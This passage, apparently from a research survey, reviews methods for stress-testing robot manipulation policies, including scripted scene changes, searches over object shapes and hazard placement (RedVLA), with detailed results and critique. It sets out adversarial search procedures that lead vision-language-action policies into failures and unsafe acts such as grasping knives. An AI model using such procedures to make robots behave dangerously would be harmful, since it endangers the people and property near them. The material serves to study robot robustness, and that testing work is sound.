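*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) built on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and tested 14 policies. A script, rather than a simulated person, changed the scene once during each rollout, when the gripper came close to the object it was approaching. The script moved the target or its destination, inserted an obstacle, added five irrelevant objects, shifted the camera, added image noise, or changed the lighting or the colors.

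To measure the effect of a change, they ran each of 8,000 cases twice. Both runs began from the same state and repeated exactly the same actions up to the moment of the change, which occurred in only one of them. Let Y⁰ be 1 if the policy succeeded without the change and 0 if it failed, and let Y¹ be the same for the run with the change. The average effect over N cases is then

Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ (Yᵢ¹ − Yᵢ⁰)

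The changes lowered every policy's success rate, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. MolmoAct2, the most successful policy, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%, and π0.5 fell from 79.7% to 65.7%. Depending on the policy, 20.8% to 56.1% of the cases it solved without the change failed with it.

Moving the target lowered success by 23.9 to 52.5 points across the 14 policies and caused the largest drop for 11 of them. Adding irrelevant objects lowered success by 3.5 to 26.3 points. Inserting an obstacle lowered it by only 1.8 to 8.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure unsafe contact, so a robot that knocked the obstacle aside could still count as successful.

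Delay may explain the losses. Many policies plan several movements at a time and carry them out before receiving a new image, so the robot keeps reaching for where the target used to be. Zhang and colleagues varied how often four of the policies received a new image. Success rates changed, but in all 18 settings they remained 11.1 to 23.0 points lower with the scene changes than without.

Some changes may also have made the task impossible. Automatic checks confirmed that moved objects rested on something, stayed within the workspace and remained visible, but not that a robot could still finish the task. The human review meant to assess feasibility was incomplete. π0.5 still succeeded in roughly 45% of the cases with a moved target, so the changes didn't make every task impossible. But without a controller that solves nearly every case, like the one in *HARP-Bench*, it's hard to tell how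 much of the drop in success is due to the policies.

Even in a feasible task, a failure after a change may not be a recovery failure, because the policy might also have failed if it had started in the changed scene. Zhang and colleagues checked this for camera shifts, using three policies and 1,000 cases for each.

| Policy | No camera shift | Shifted from the start | Shifted mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
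| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

X-VLA could hardly do anything from the new viewpoint, so its mid-task failures are weak evidence about recovery. All three policies did slightly better when the shift came midway than when it was there from the start, presumably because they had already made some progress. A recovery problem is clearest when a policy solves a case without the shift and with it from the start, but fails when the shift comes midway. The mid-task shift turned at least 866 successes into failures, and 84 of them, fewer than one in ten, fit this pattern.

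Moved targets, the most damaging change, have no equivalent control. A policy that fails after the target moves may be unable to correct its reach, or it may be bad at reaching the new position even when the target starts there.

### Searching over what a person does

The scripts in both benchmarks follow fixed lists of events, and neither uses earlier failures to choose the next test. Before VLAs existed, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) showed in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* that an automated search can also vary human behavior. They tested systems in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses which object the person wants and helps to reach it. These systems used hand-designed planning rather than a learned policy, so their failures don't carry over directly to today's policies, but the search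 method could work with any robot that a simulator can run.

Searching for the single worst scenario would not have been very informative. It would probably have found a user who always pushes the joystick the wrong way. Fontaine and Nikolaidis instead looked for many different failures with an algorithm called MAP-Elites:

1. The program generates random scenarios. Each consists of the positions φ of two or three bottles and a list θ of five sideways errors in the simulated user's path, each up to 5 cm.
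2. It simulates each scenario until the robot reaches the right bottle or 10 seconds pass. The score f(θ, φ) is the time taken, so a high score means poor performance.
3. It sorts the scenarios into a grid. One axis is the distance between the user's bottle and the nearest other bottle, and the other is the size of the user's errors, √(Σ dᵢ²), where dᵢ is the i-th error. Each cell keeps only its highest-scoring scenario.
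4. It picks a stored scenario at random, changes it slightly and returns to step 2.

With two bottles and this grid, 10,000 scenarios filled 63.0% of the cells, compared with 48.4% for random sampling and 38.9% for a standard optimizer.

The search found that the robot could approach the wrong bottle and get stuck there while the simulated user kept steering toward the right one. This happened with a very erratic user, as expected, but also with an almost perfect user when one bottle stood directly behind the other. On its way to the far bottle, the robot came close to the near one and stopped because its software assigned a high probability to that bottle being the goal. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced the problem to how the software calculated the cost of reaching a nearby object. When they removed that part of the calculation, the robot reached the right bottle. They also found that a user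 could free the robot by pushing the joystick as hard as possible.

This failure counts as semantic confusion because the robot misread which object the person wanted, as a recovery breakdown because it didn't correct its mistake, and as an edge case because, with a careful user, the failure depended on a particular arrangement of the bottles. A count that allowed only one label per failure would leave out two of these. The search found this mistake about what the person wanted even though it varied only positions and steering errors.

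In another system, which blended the person's commands with the robot's, the search found collisions that happened when the person steered around one side of an obstacle and the robot around the other. Each path was safe, but their average led into the obstacle. The researchers reproduced some of the scenarios they had found on a real robot with a real joystick.

In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023), Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues extended the approach to a person and a robot working on different objects in a shared space. They trained a neural network to predict which scenarios would go badly, which reduced the number of slow simulations they had to run. In one failure, the robot identified the object the person was heading for too late and had to travel back to another. In a different scenario, it identified the person's object correctly, but its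 straight path brought the arm close to its joint limits, and it lost time planning a new path.

Bhatt and colleagues recreated four scenarios on a real arm, with a person copying the simulated human's movements, and all four failures recurred. This shows that the failures can happen, but not that they are common, because the person followed a script. They argue that a study with people behaving freely would need very many participants to observe such rare failures. The search also exposed errors in the simulator's model of the arm, which made some positions unreachable in simulation that the real arm could reach.

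### Do recovery failures need a human tester?

Recovery failures can be found without a person inventing disturbances. The robots in the study by Yu and Qiu failed to recover from their own slips on fixed tasks, with no one disturbing them. In simulation, scripted interruptions stopped policies and a capable hand-written controller from finishing tasks they could otherwise do. The real xArm did need someone to reach in and take the object, but that person was following instructions.

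Testers can also study recovery without changing anything mid-task. A cheap arm slips often during a long task, and a simulator can start a rollout from a failure state, such as a mug that has already tipped over. A mid-task change is useful because it lets testers produce a specific disturbance on demand. But to show that a policy's problem is recovery, testers also need runs without the change and runs with the change in place from the start.

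People may associate recovery failures with human testing because most automated tests don't cover them well, even if finding them doesn't require a human. According to *CARE* (2026), which introduces a method for correcting robot errors, most manipulation benchmarks start from predefined states and offer little opportunity to test recovery from failures along the way. A search that varies only the starting scene can still find recovery failures after a missed grasp, but it can't move a mug while the robot is reaching for it. Adding the time and type of a disturbance to the search space would allow this.

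People may still be better at inventing disturbances that nobody has scripted, but none of these studies compared improvising testers with a script or a search on the same policy. Human judgment is more clearly useful for deciding whether a disturbed task is still possible, and for noticing when a robot completes it by shoving an obstacle out of the way.

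## Searching over object shapes and motor limits

Geometric Red-Teaming, the shape search by Goel and colleagues, changes only the surface of one object and keeps the scene and task fixed. ("Red-teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Automated search is expected to find narrow geometric failures, and this method fits that expectation better than most. The study also compares deformation sites chosen by hand with sites chosen by a vision-language model, which is the closest this literature comes to comparing people with machines.

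### How the search deforms an object

The simulator represents the object as a mesh, a closed surface made of small triangles. Moving every corner of every triangle independently would produce a spiky mess. The search instead moves a few handle points, holds a set of anchor points in place, and lets the rest of the surface follow smoothly, like clay that someone pulls in a few spots. The loop is the one from the mug example, with the details filled in:

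1. A person or a vision-language model chooses the handle and anchor points.
2. The program creates ten candidate shapes by giving the handles small random displacements. In each round it changes only half of the handles of each candidate, so that it can refine one part of a shape without undoing the rest.
3. It computes the smooth surface that fits the new handle positions.
4. It runs the frozen policy, meaning one that does no further learning, on each shape from many random starting positions. There were 64 for grasping, 128 for insertion and 4,096 for drawers.
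5. It forms the next ten candidates from the shapes on which the policy did worst and returns to step 2, for ten rounds in all.

One search takes between half an hour and four hours on a single graphics card. In symbols, the program looks for

θ* = argmin J(π, D_θ(M)), over all θ in Θ for which D_θ(M) is in G(M)

- M is the original mesh.
- θ is the list of handle displacements, and Θ is the set of all such lists that the program may try.
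- D_θ(M) is the mesh after the deformation.
- G(M) is the set of physically plausible deformations of M.
- J is the measured performance of the policy π, which is the success rate for grasping and insertion, and the distance the drawer opened for drawers.
- θ* is the list of displacements that gives the lowest performance.

No formula tests whether a shape belongs to G(M). Plausibility comes from the anchors, the small displacements and the way the program computes the surface in step 3. It solves

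V* = argmin ‖LV − ∇ᵀAR‖² + λ‖K_aV − T_a‖², over all V

V holds the positions of all the mesh corners. R gives the intended stretch and rotation of each triangle, and L, ∇ and A are fixed matrices that come from the original mesh. The first term is small when the triangles' stretch and rotation match R. In the second term, K_a picks out the anchors and T_a holds their fixed positions, so the term grows when an anchor moves. λ sets how strictly the anchors are held in place. The program then adjusts R until the handles in the solution V* reach their new positions.

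Users can also cap the average distance the handles move. If a candidate exceeds the cap, the program shrinks all of the candidate's displacements by the same factor, which keeps their directions.

### What the search broke in simulation

Goel and colleagues tested four policies. Contact-GraspNet, a network that proposes grasps from depth images, picked up 22 household objects. A second policy opened drawers, and the other two inserted a USB plug into a socket. One USB policy was "state-based", meaning it received the positions of the arm and the socket but no measurement of the plug's shape. The other also received a point cloud, a set of 3D points from depth cameras.

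None of the four takes an instruction, and the grasping trials had one object on the table, so this search could not find semantic confusion.

The next table gives the relative drop in performance on the worst shape. For example, a fall from 80% to 20% success is a relative drop of 75%. The table also gives the typical increase in surface irregularity for the ten worst shapes, calculated from the angles at the corners of the mesh.

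| Task | Drop, handles chosen by hand | Drop, handles chosen by model | Added irregularity, by hand | Added irregularity, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 63.4% | 76.3% | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| Opening drawers | 98.9% | 61.9% | 0.054 | 1.517 |
| Insertion, state-based | 73.95% | 67.4% | 0.096 | 0.286 |
| Insertion, point cloud | 71.7% | 77.7% | 0.155 | 0.358 |

With a cap on how far the handles could move, the drops were smaller but still large: 58.3% for grasping, 44.7% for drawers, and 60.9% and 43.4% for the two insertion policies.

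These figures probably overstate the damage somewhat, especially for grasping. Each is the largest drop among about 100 shapes, and with only 64 attempts per shape, some shapes will look bad by chance. Suppose that deformation had no effect on an object that the robot grasps 25% of the time, the lowest rate the study accepted. If the attempts were independent, the worst of 100 shapes would still show a success rate of around 12%, an apparent drop of about half. For an object that the robot grasps 80% of the time, the apparent drop would be about a sixth. Retesting the worst shapes with new starting positions would remove this effect.

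A grasp counted as a success if the object stayed in the gripper while the robot lifted it, moved it 10 cm sideways and brought it back. An insertion counted if the plug ended within 3 mm of its full depth and four marked points on it were, on average, within 15 cm of their counterparts on the socket. A USB plug is shorter than 15 cm, so if the paper states that limit correctly, success at insertion depended almost entirely on the 3 mm rule.

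### Handles chosen by hand and by a model

The hand-picked handles and the model each won two of the comparisons in the table, but some of the margins are much stronger evidence than others.

The two insertion results are close to ties. The state-based policy inserted the original plug 96% of the time, so drops of 73.95% and 67.4% leave success rates of about 25% and 31%. With 128 rollouts per shape, that is 32 successes against 40, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap for the point-cloud policy is about as small. People did better on one policy and the model did better on the other. Goel and colleagues say this is because hand-picked handles changed the parts that make mechanical contact, while the model's handles changed what the cameras see. They may be right, but the differences are too small to support that explanation.

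The drawer result is much clearer. Handles picked by people led to shapes on which the policy hardly opened the drawer at all. Handles picked by the model led to surfaces with about 28 times as much added irregularity, yet did less harm. The location of a change evidently matters more than its size. The people who picked the handles may have known which part of a drawer a robot has to pull.

Another experiment in the same paper changes how to interpret the comparison for grasping. It used the same 22 objects but included handles that a program picked at random from evenly spread candidates.

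| Choice of handles | Search method | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Random | random displacements only | 63.3% |
| Model | random displacements only | 65.1% |
| Random | full search | 68.4% |
| All candidates | full search | 71.4% |
| Model | full search | 76.3% |

Hand-picked handles reached 63.4% with the full search, compared with 68.4% for random handles with the same search and 63.3% for random handles without it. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model identified important contact regions that people overlook. The model did beat random choice, which fits that idea, but the people's choices may also have been unusually poor, since they did no better than random ones. The number of handles could matter too, because using every candidate led to a larger drop than using a random few. The random sets had as many handles as the model chose on average, but the paper doesn't give the number that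 people chose.

The people and the model may also have had different aims. The model, GPT-4o, proposed several sets of handles from four views of the object with numbered points. A second prompt told it to rank them, first by whether similar objects exist in the real world and then by how useful they would be for attacking a grasping policy. The paper doesn't say who chose the handles by hand, what they were trying to achieve or how long they took. The model also did poorly on USB connectors. Goel and colleagues attribute this to a lack of such parts in its training data and recommend choosing handles by hand in such cases.

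Most importantly, the same optimizer ran in both arms of the comparison. The people chose the handles but didn't decide how far to move them, try something else after watching the robot fail, or judge the outcomes. The results therefore compare two ways of telling a program where to search, not people with automated search. They also don't support the idea that human testers and programs find different classes of failure, because every failure in both arms came from a change in shape.

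These results suggest that people and automated search are more useful together. On drawers, knowing where to search helped more than any amount of distortion elsewhere. On grasping, the optimizer increased the drop by 5 points with random handles and by 11 points with the model's handles.

### The printed shapes on real robots

Goel and colleagues 3D-printed four of the deformed objects, along with the originals, and tested them on real arms. The starting positions varied from trial to trial.

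| Object | Arm | Trials per shape | Success with the original | Success with the deformed object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB plug, first shape | xArm 6 | 40 | 90% | 22.5% |
| USB plug, second shape | xArm 6 | 40 | 90% | 55% |
| Mustard bottle | Franka | 20 | 80% | 30% |
| Screwdriver | Franka | 20 | 90% | 35% |

Simulation had given success rates of 25% and 45% for the plugs, close to the real results. The real results also aren't biased by picking the worst of 100 shapes, because the robot ran new trials on shapes already selected. The originals were printed too, so the plastic can't explain the difference. A caption on the project's website describes the policy as failing consistently on the second plug shape, but it succeeded in 22 of 40 trials.

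Retraining showed that both deformed plugs could fit into the socket, so the policy was at fault when it failed to insert them. Goel and colleagues trained the state-based policy further on the original plug together with one deformed plug. On the real arm, its success rate rose from 22.5% to 90% for the first shape and from 55% to 82.5% for the second. It still inserted the original plug in 85% and 95% of trials, respectively. Before retraining, it had learned a movement too specific to the original plug. The paper reports no such check for the printed bottle and screwdriver.

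The program proposed these shapes in simulation, and tests on the real robots confirmed the failures, so the sim-to-real gap did not create them. These tests can't show how many real failures the simulation missed, because nobody searched for shapes on the real arms.

### Why a small change makes a bottle slip

A gripper holds an object by friction. At each fingertip, the force along the surface can't exceed the force pressing into it times the coefficient of friction:

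‖f_t‖ ≤ μ‖f_n‖

Here f_t is the part of the force along the surface, f_n is the part perpendicular to it, and μ is the coefficient of friction. The object slips if holding it against its weight or a jolt requires f_t to be greater than μf_n.

Take two fingers that each squeeze with force F and carry half of the weight W. Each finger pushes mainly inward and slightly upward, at an angle of arctan(W/2F) above the horizontal. The grip holds if this push lies within arctan(μ) of the direction perpendicular to the surface. Now let the sides lean inward by an angle α, so that the object gets narrower toward the top. The condition becomes

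α + arctan(W/2F) ≤ arctan(μ)

With μ = 0.6, the friction angle is 31°. For a 1 kg object squeezed with 20 N, the weight uses up 14°, which leaves 17° for the lean of the sides. With a squeeze of 10 N, only 5° remain. A robot can therefore hold a straight-sided bottle securely but drop one whose sides lean slightly more, because its grip on the first bottle was already close to the friction limit.

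Shifting an object's center of mass can also create a torque that friction at the fingertips has to resist. For a 1 kg object whose center of mass lies 2 cm to one side of the line between the fingertips, this torque is about 0.2 newton-meters.

In *AdvGrasp*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that searches for ways to deform an object so that, under a fixed grasp, it twists more and is held less firmly. In simulation, the grip force needed to lift a 1 kg soup can with two fingers rose from 16.2 N to 32.0 N. They also 3D-printed the can and a cosmetics bottle, adding lead balls to bring them to 1 kg. With a grip force of 20 N on the can and 30 N on the bottle, a real gripper lifted the originals but dropped the deformed versions.

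Changing the shape near the fingers doesn't always make an object harder to hold. In the two-fingered tests by Wang and colleagues, the required force went up for 14 of 20 objects and down for the other six. A toy airplane became twice as easy to lift. Their program optimized grasp-quality formulas, which only roughly predict what happens in a simulated lift. Geometric Red-Teaming scores every shape by running the policy, so it doesn't carry changes that help the robot into the next round.

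Running the policy also exposes errors that a fixed grasp would hide, because Contact-GraspNet chooses a new grasp for the deformed object. Goel and colleagues attribute the bottle's failure to slipping but the screwdriver's to a badly placed grasp. By the definitions used so far, the screwdriver case is an affordance error, because the robot misidentified where the object could be gripped. A program with no information about screwdrivers found this error by changing the object's shape, even though affordance errors are the kind people are expected to find.

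### Why a small change makes a plug jam

Goel and colleagues describe a different mechanism for the plug, in which it turns between the gripper's fingers when it touches the socket. In one USB plug deformation that they analyze in detail, dense anchor points kept the metal end almost unchanged, so most of the change was in the body, which the gripper holds.

A plug with a changed body can sit at a slight angle in the gripper. If the plug extends 20 mm beyond the fingertips, an error of 3° moves its tip sideways by 1 mm, and the tip hits the rim of the socket. The rim pushes back off-center, which turns the plug further if the fingers have lost some of their hold on the body. The state-based policy has no measurement of the plug's shape, so it guides the hand as if the tip were where the original plug's tip would be.

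Two studies of other policies support parts of this account. *ShapeGen* (2026), which generates training data for objects of varied shapes, makes the general point that the parts that have to meet no longer line up when the same movement is replayed with a differently shaped object. *ForceDelta-VLA* (2026) adds force-based corrections to a VLA. Its failed USB insertions often began with contact on the rim or a slightly wrong angle. Once the plug jammed, the robot often kept pushing and didn't back out far enough to try again.

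An insertion can fail both because of a geometric error of a millimeter and because the robot doesn't respond to that error, which is a recovery breakdown. A search that records only "not inserted" doesn't separate these two causes.

Newer systems respond to contact better. *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a real arm with feedback from cameras, force readings and touch sensors. The model inserted 15 types of connector in 136 of 150 trials with no training on the task, though a successful insertion took more than six minutes on average. These were ordinary connectors, so the result doesn't show whether a shape search would make this system fail too. But an agent that detects the plug bending in its grip has a chance to correct the error, which the state-based policy of 2025 did not have.

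### Are these failures edge cases?

The search by Goel and colleagues returns the worst shapes it found, but it doesn't show how wide a range of similar shapes also causes failures. A policy might fail on a bottle only at one exact curvature, or at every curvature beyond some limit.

The random baseline, which applied random displacements to random handles, produced an average drop of 63.3% on the worst shape. Some of this is luck, for the reasons given above. But if the baseline also tried about 100 shapes per object, harmful shapes can't be extremely rare among small deformations. The search found harmful shapes sooner, and the ones it found caused larger drops. For many of the objects, the policy may be generally fragile rather than failing only in edge cases.

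A follow-up master's thesis, *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (Goel, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It introduces CrashGen, a diffusion model that generates handle displacements for a given object. Goel trained it on displacements found by earlier searches, and it produces new ones in seconds instead of hours. In simulation, it generated shapes that caused failures for more than 80% of objects that were not in its training data.

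CrashGen's success suggests that the policy makes similar mistakes on many objects, since a model trained on other objects could hardly predict an object's weak spot if it were unrelated to theirs. This evidence is weaker the more often random deformations would cause failures in the same test, and the earlier baseline suggests that they would do so fairly often.

Goel trained Contact-GraspNet further on a mixture of original objects and CrashGen's variants. Compared with further training on the originals alone, this raised grasp success on unseen objects by up to 21% in simulation and 30% on a real robot. These gains suggest that the variants exposed more than isolated quirks of the training objects, since fixing such quirks would not have helped with new objects.

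### A defect near the motor limits

*Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a better example of a true edge case. It tests surgical-type software on a simulated five-motor robot that withdraws a needle from an eye. The needle must pass through a fixed entry point, the "remote center of motion" (RCM), without touching the surrounding tissue. The software is a conventional controller written by engineers, not a learned policy, so its defects may not resemble those of a VLA.

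Jiang and colleagues tested two versions of the controller, one with a rare defect that appears only when two motors approach the ends of their ranges, and one with that defect repaired. They used two methods. The first drew the starting angles and depth of the needle at random. The second used a genetic algorithm, which builds new tests by recombining and slightly altering earlier ones, and favored starting positions that had led to failures. Each method ran 18,412 tests on each version. The last column covers tests in which two motors were within the outer 10% of their ranges.

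| Method | Controller | Failures overall | Failures near the motor limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | defective | 613 (3.3%) | 47 of 775 (6.1%) |
| Random | repaired | 624 (3.4%) | 32 of 753 (4.2%) |
| Genetic algorithm | defective | 16,803 (91.3%) | 10,219 of 10,698 (95.5%) |
| Genetic algorithm | repaired | 16,477 (89.5%) | 9,432 of 10,062 (93.7%) |

In random testing, the repaired version failed slightly more often overall than the defective one. With the genetic algorithm, the defective version failed 1.8 percentage points more often, a gap larger than the variation between repeated runs.

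Near the motor limits, however, both methods found a gap of about 1.8 points. Random testing ran only about 750 tests per version there, so a difference of 15 failures could be chance. The genetic algorithm's advantage was that it ran 13 to 14 times as many tests there. An engineer who already suspected the motor limits could have got the same benefit by sampling only in that region.

Jiang and colleagues knew about the defect in advance, and they started the genetic algorithm with information from earlier tests about where failures were likely. The study therefore doesn't show that the search would have discovered an unknown defect. Because other faults cause the same kinds of failure, they also couldn't attribute any single failure to this defect and could only compare the failure rates of the two versions.

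The study also shows that a search can find many failures that are mostly alike. Jiang and colleagues sorted the repaired controller's failures into seven patterns by where the needle tip had been before it first broke a safety rule. Of the genetic algorithm's 16,477 failures, 97% followed one pattern, in which the tip went straight from inside the eye into the forbidden tissue. The remaining 3% covered the other six patterns, including one in which the needle left the eye correctly, went back into the entry channel and then hit the tissue.

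The choice of variables affected the variety of failures more than the search method did. The genetic algorithm found all seven failure patterns when it varied the needle's angles and depth, but only two, among 12,526 failures, when it varied the tip's x, y and z coordinates. Random testing with angles and depth found six patterns among 624 failures. A systematic sweep that ran one test in each of 5,075 small regions found only three patterns, because starting positions within the same region could lead to different failures.

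Jiang and colleagues suggest adapting their method to VLAs such as OpenVLA, but they note that varying geometry alone would not be enough. Such a policy also responds to the scene's appearance, the instruction's wording and what has happened so far, so a search would have to vary those too.

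## Searching over object positions and scene appearance

A search over object shapes doesn't change the rest of the scene, so it can't show what a robot does when an unexpected object is in its way or the light turns blue. Four other methods vary the positions of objects, the lighting, the colors or the clutter. Most record only whether the task succeeded. One also checks for specific unsafe events, such as picking up a knife, so it reveals more about the kinds of failure a search over scenes can find.

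### Moving a hazard into the gripper's path

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, looked for places to put a hazardous object so that a VLA does something dangerous while following an ordinary instruction. (They are not the group behind *LIBERO-MAX*.) They used the simulated LIBERO tasks and left the instructions unchanged. Formally, the program looks for a starting scene s′ that solves

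max E[J_C(τ)] over s′, subject to E[J_R(τ)] ≥ δ

- τ is the rollout that the policy produces from s′.
- J_C measures how much unsafe behavior the rollout contains.
- J_R measures progress on the task, and δ is the least that counts as success.

A rule in the simulator defines each unsafe event. Some events happen in a single moment, such as closing the gripper around a knife. Others build up over time, such as knocking a bowl repeatedly, and some require two steps in order, such as turning on a stove and then putting a book on it.

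The method works like this:

1. The program records the gripper's path in an ordinary rollout. It marks the places where the gripper closes, where it travels more than 5 cm within 20 control steps, and where it shakes up and down.
2. A person chooses an unsafe event and a matching object, puts the object in one of the marked places, and adjusts it until a trial policy causes the event.
3. The program runs the policy under test. If the event doesn't happen, the program finds the point x* where the gripper came closest to the object. For grasping events, it uses the nearest point where the gripper closed.
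4. It moves the object from its position p toward that point: p_new = p + α(x* − p)/‖x* − p‖, with α = 1 cm. If the object would overlap with something else, the program halves the step until it fits.
5. It returns to step 3, for up to ten rounds, and stops as soon as the event happens.

The program can therefore move an object at most 10 cm from where the person put it.

### How much the search added

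Zhang and colleagues built 135 scenarios and ran ten trials of each on six policies. The unsafe event occurred in 64.9% of trials for OpenVLA and 95.5% for π0.5. The rates for the other four policies were in between.

These averages weight ten groups of scenarios equally, although the groups range from 3 to 35 scenarios. OpenVLA's average is low mostly because of four small groups, 14 scenarios in all, that involve two steps in order. OpenVLA caused the event in only 23% to 28% of trials in those groups, probably because it often can't complete such long tasks. If every scenario counted equally, its rate would be about 87%.

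| Policy | Unsafe event within ten rounds | Unsafe, task completed | Unsafe, task attempted | Unsafe, total collapse | Unsafe event in one run of the optimized scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9% | 36.1% | 25.3% | 3.4% | 45.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5% | 46.8% | 40.7% | 3.0% | 70.5% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9% | 49.9% | 37.8% | 2.2% | 64.3% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6% | 48.1% | 40.2% | 3.4% | 69.5% |
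| π0 | 93.2% | 57.6% | 34.2% | 1.3% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 | 95.5% | 63.6% | 29.5% | 2.4% | 59.3% |

Total collapse, in which the robot touched nothing relevant to the task, was rare. Far more often, the robot completed the task but did something dangerous along the way. A success checker that tests only for task completion would count those rollouts as successes. The middle category, attempted tasks, is broad, however, because touching one relevant object counts as an attempt, even if the robot only brushes against the bowl and then carries off the knife.

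The last column matters most for judging the search. It shows how often the event occurred when Zhang and colleagues ran each optimized scene once more, which was much less often than the first column suggests. The search runs for up to ten rounds and stops the first time the event occurs. Policies don't behave identically every time, so some of these events would have happened without moving the object.

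Results from before the optimization support this. With the object where the person had left it, a single run produced the event in 38.7% to 57.0% of cases, depending on the policy. For π0, repeating the unchanged scene up to five times raised the rate to 82.6%, compared with 89.3% for five runs of the optimized scenes. Optimization raised the single-run rate only slightly for π0.5, from 57.0% to 59.3%, but raised it from 46.9% to 70.5% for OpenVLA-OFT.

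Zhang and colleagues also tested each policy on the scenes optimized for the others. They conclude that the search finds features specific to each policy, because scenes generally work best against the policy they were optimized for. That pattern doesn't hold for π0 or π0.5 in single runs. Of the six sets of scenes, π0's own were the least effective against it, and π0.5 caused more unsafe events in OpenVLA's scenes (65.4%) than in its own (59.3%). Many of these positions seem to be unsafe for a knife whichever policy controls the arm.

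### What people contributed

People did most of the inventive work. Before the search began, they wrote the list of unsafe events and assembled the object library. Three annotators and a reviewer, all with backgrounds in robotics or AI for robots, then built the scenes in a 3D editor. Each scene took three to five minutes, so all 135 would have taken roughly 7 to 11 hours.

Before the search started, a person had already made one policy fail with the same object in almost the same place. The failure rates before optimization therefore roughly measure what people achieved with the help of the marked regions, and the later gains measure what the search added. The average gain across all combinations of policies and scenes was 10.3 percentage points for a single run. On π0, the search did clearly worse when it started from random positions instead of the people's positions.

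The comparison between people and the program favors the program, because the annotators stopped at the first placement that worked on the trial policy. If they had watched the policy under test and moved the knife for ten rounds, as the search did, they might have matched or beaten it.

The predefined list also limits what the search can discover. The search can find a new place for a knife, but it can't identify a spilled drink next to a power strip as a hazard unless someone has written a rule for it. Zhang and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest generating scenarios automatically.

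The rules can also misclassify a robot's behavior. One rule counts any firm grasp of a knife as misuse. If a knife lies across a bowl, a robot might carefully pick it up by the handle and put it aside before moving the bowl, and the rule would count this as a failure.

It's also uncertain whether all the tasks remained possible. The annotators and the reviewer had to agree that a safe path existed, but the search then moved the object and checked only for physical problems such as overlapping objects. Some scenarios gradually move the target out of the robot's reach. In the scenarios where robots damage themselves through repeated force, the six policies completed the task in 3% to 37% of trials. As with *LIBERO-MAX*, there was no reference controller to show how much of the low completion rates was due to the policies rather than to impossible tasks.

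### Knives and cups on a real table

To check the results on hardware, Zhang and colleagues ran π0 and π0.5 on Franka arms in three tasks, which were to put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl. The policies succeeded in over 90% of trials without hazards. The researchers then laid a knife on the target object and stood cups along the arm's route. The robot grasped the knife in the cup and pear tasks and knocked over the obstacle cups in the carrot and pear tasks. Both happened in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task.

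The description of this experiment mentions no optimization. People seem to have placed the objects by hand, and a search could hardly improve on a knife lying directly on the target. The trials show that real robots make these mistakes, but they don't test whether positions found in simulation also cause failures on a real table. Goel and colleagues ran a test of that kind for object shapes by printing the plugs their search had found. The equivalent here would be to copy the optimized positions onto a real table and compare them with the positions the annotators started from.

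Ten trials per task is also a small sample. If a robot picks up the knife in nine of ten trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboART, a method meant to avoid running the robot in difficult conditions. RoboART edits camera images from ordinary conditions to show, for example, blue light or a person beside the table, then estimates how unfamiliar the edited scene is to the policy.

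They trained two policies on more than 3,000 demonstrations of a real arm grasping objects on a pink mat. One is a standard diffusion policy, and the other is a hybrid that uses a motion planner for longer movements. An operator marks the target in the camera image, so neither policy takes instructions in words. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 trials under ordinary conditions.

The method has five steps:

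1. People choose the changes to test. In this study there were twelve: three colors of light, three colors of mat, four added objects (a black and a white trash can, a laptop and a candle), a person standing close by, and a different table height.
2. For each image, Google's Imagen 3 produces four edited versions from a written prompt. A vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all. This gives 100 edited images per change.
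3. The policy's own network converts each image o into a list of numbers φ(o). The program finds the k most similar training images and computes the average distance s(o) = (1/k) Σᵢ [1 − cos(φ(o), φ(oᵢ))].
4. It sets a threshold τ so that about 35% of ordinary images lie above it, to match the policy's ordinary failure rate.
5. For each change, it predicts that the success rate will equal the share of edited images at or below τ.

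If 90 of the 100 images with a different table height lie above τ, for example, the predicted success rate is 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues then made the twelve changes in the real world and ran more than 500 trials, at least 20 for each policy under each change.

| Policy | Rank correlation between predicted and measured success | Average gap between predicted and measured success |
|---|---|---|
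| Hybrid | 0.8 | 10 percentage points |
| Standard diffusion | 0.7 | 19 percentage points |

They describe gaps of this size as roughly what chance would produce with 20 trials, which is reasonable for the hybrid policy. If the true success rate is 50%, a 20-trial measurement will be off by about 9 points on average. The standard policy's gap of 19 points is about twice that, so some of it must come from the method.

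They also used different values of k and different numbers of training images for the two policies. If they chose these settings after seeing the hardware results, the predictions for a new policy could be worse.

Better image editing might not help much. The edits have visible flaws, such as colored light that leaves the shadows unchanged, and an added object's geometry can differ between the two camera views. But when Majumdar and colleagues applied the same distance measure to real photographs of the changed scenes, the average gaps were 20 and 21 points. These figures are noisier because they rest on about 20 photographs per change. They still suggest that the larger problem is assuming that an unfamiliar scene leads to failure, since a policy can cope with an image unlike anything in its training data and fail on one that looks ordinary.

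Changing the table's height by a few centimeters cut the hybrid policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made almost no difference. Majumdar and colleagues point out that one might expect the opposite, since the training data included many object positions. RoboART predicted this correctly, but its prediction may reflect a change of color as well as height, because the published prompt for the table-height edit recolors the mat before the program enlarges the table in the image.

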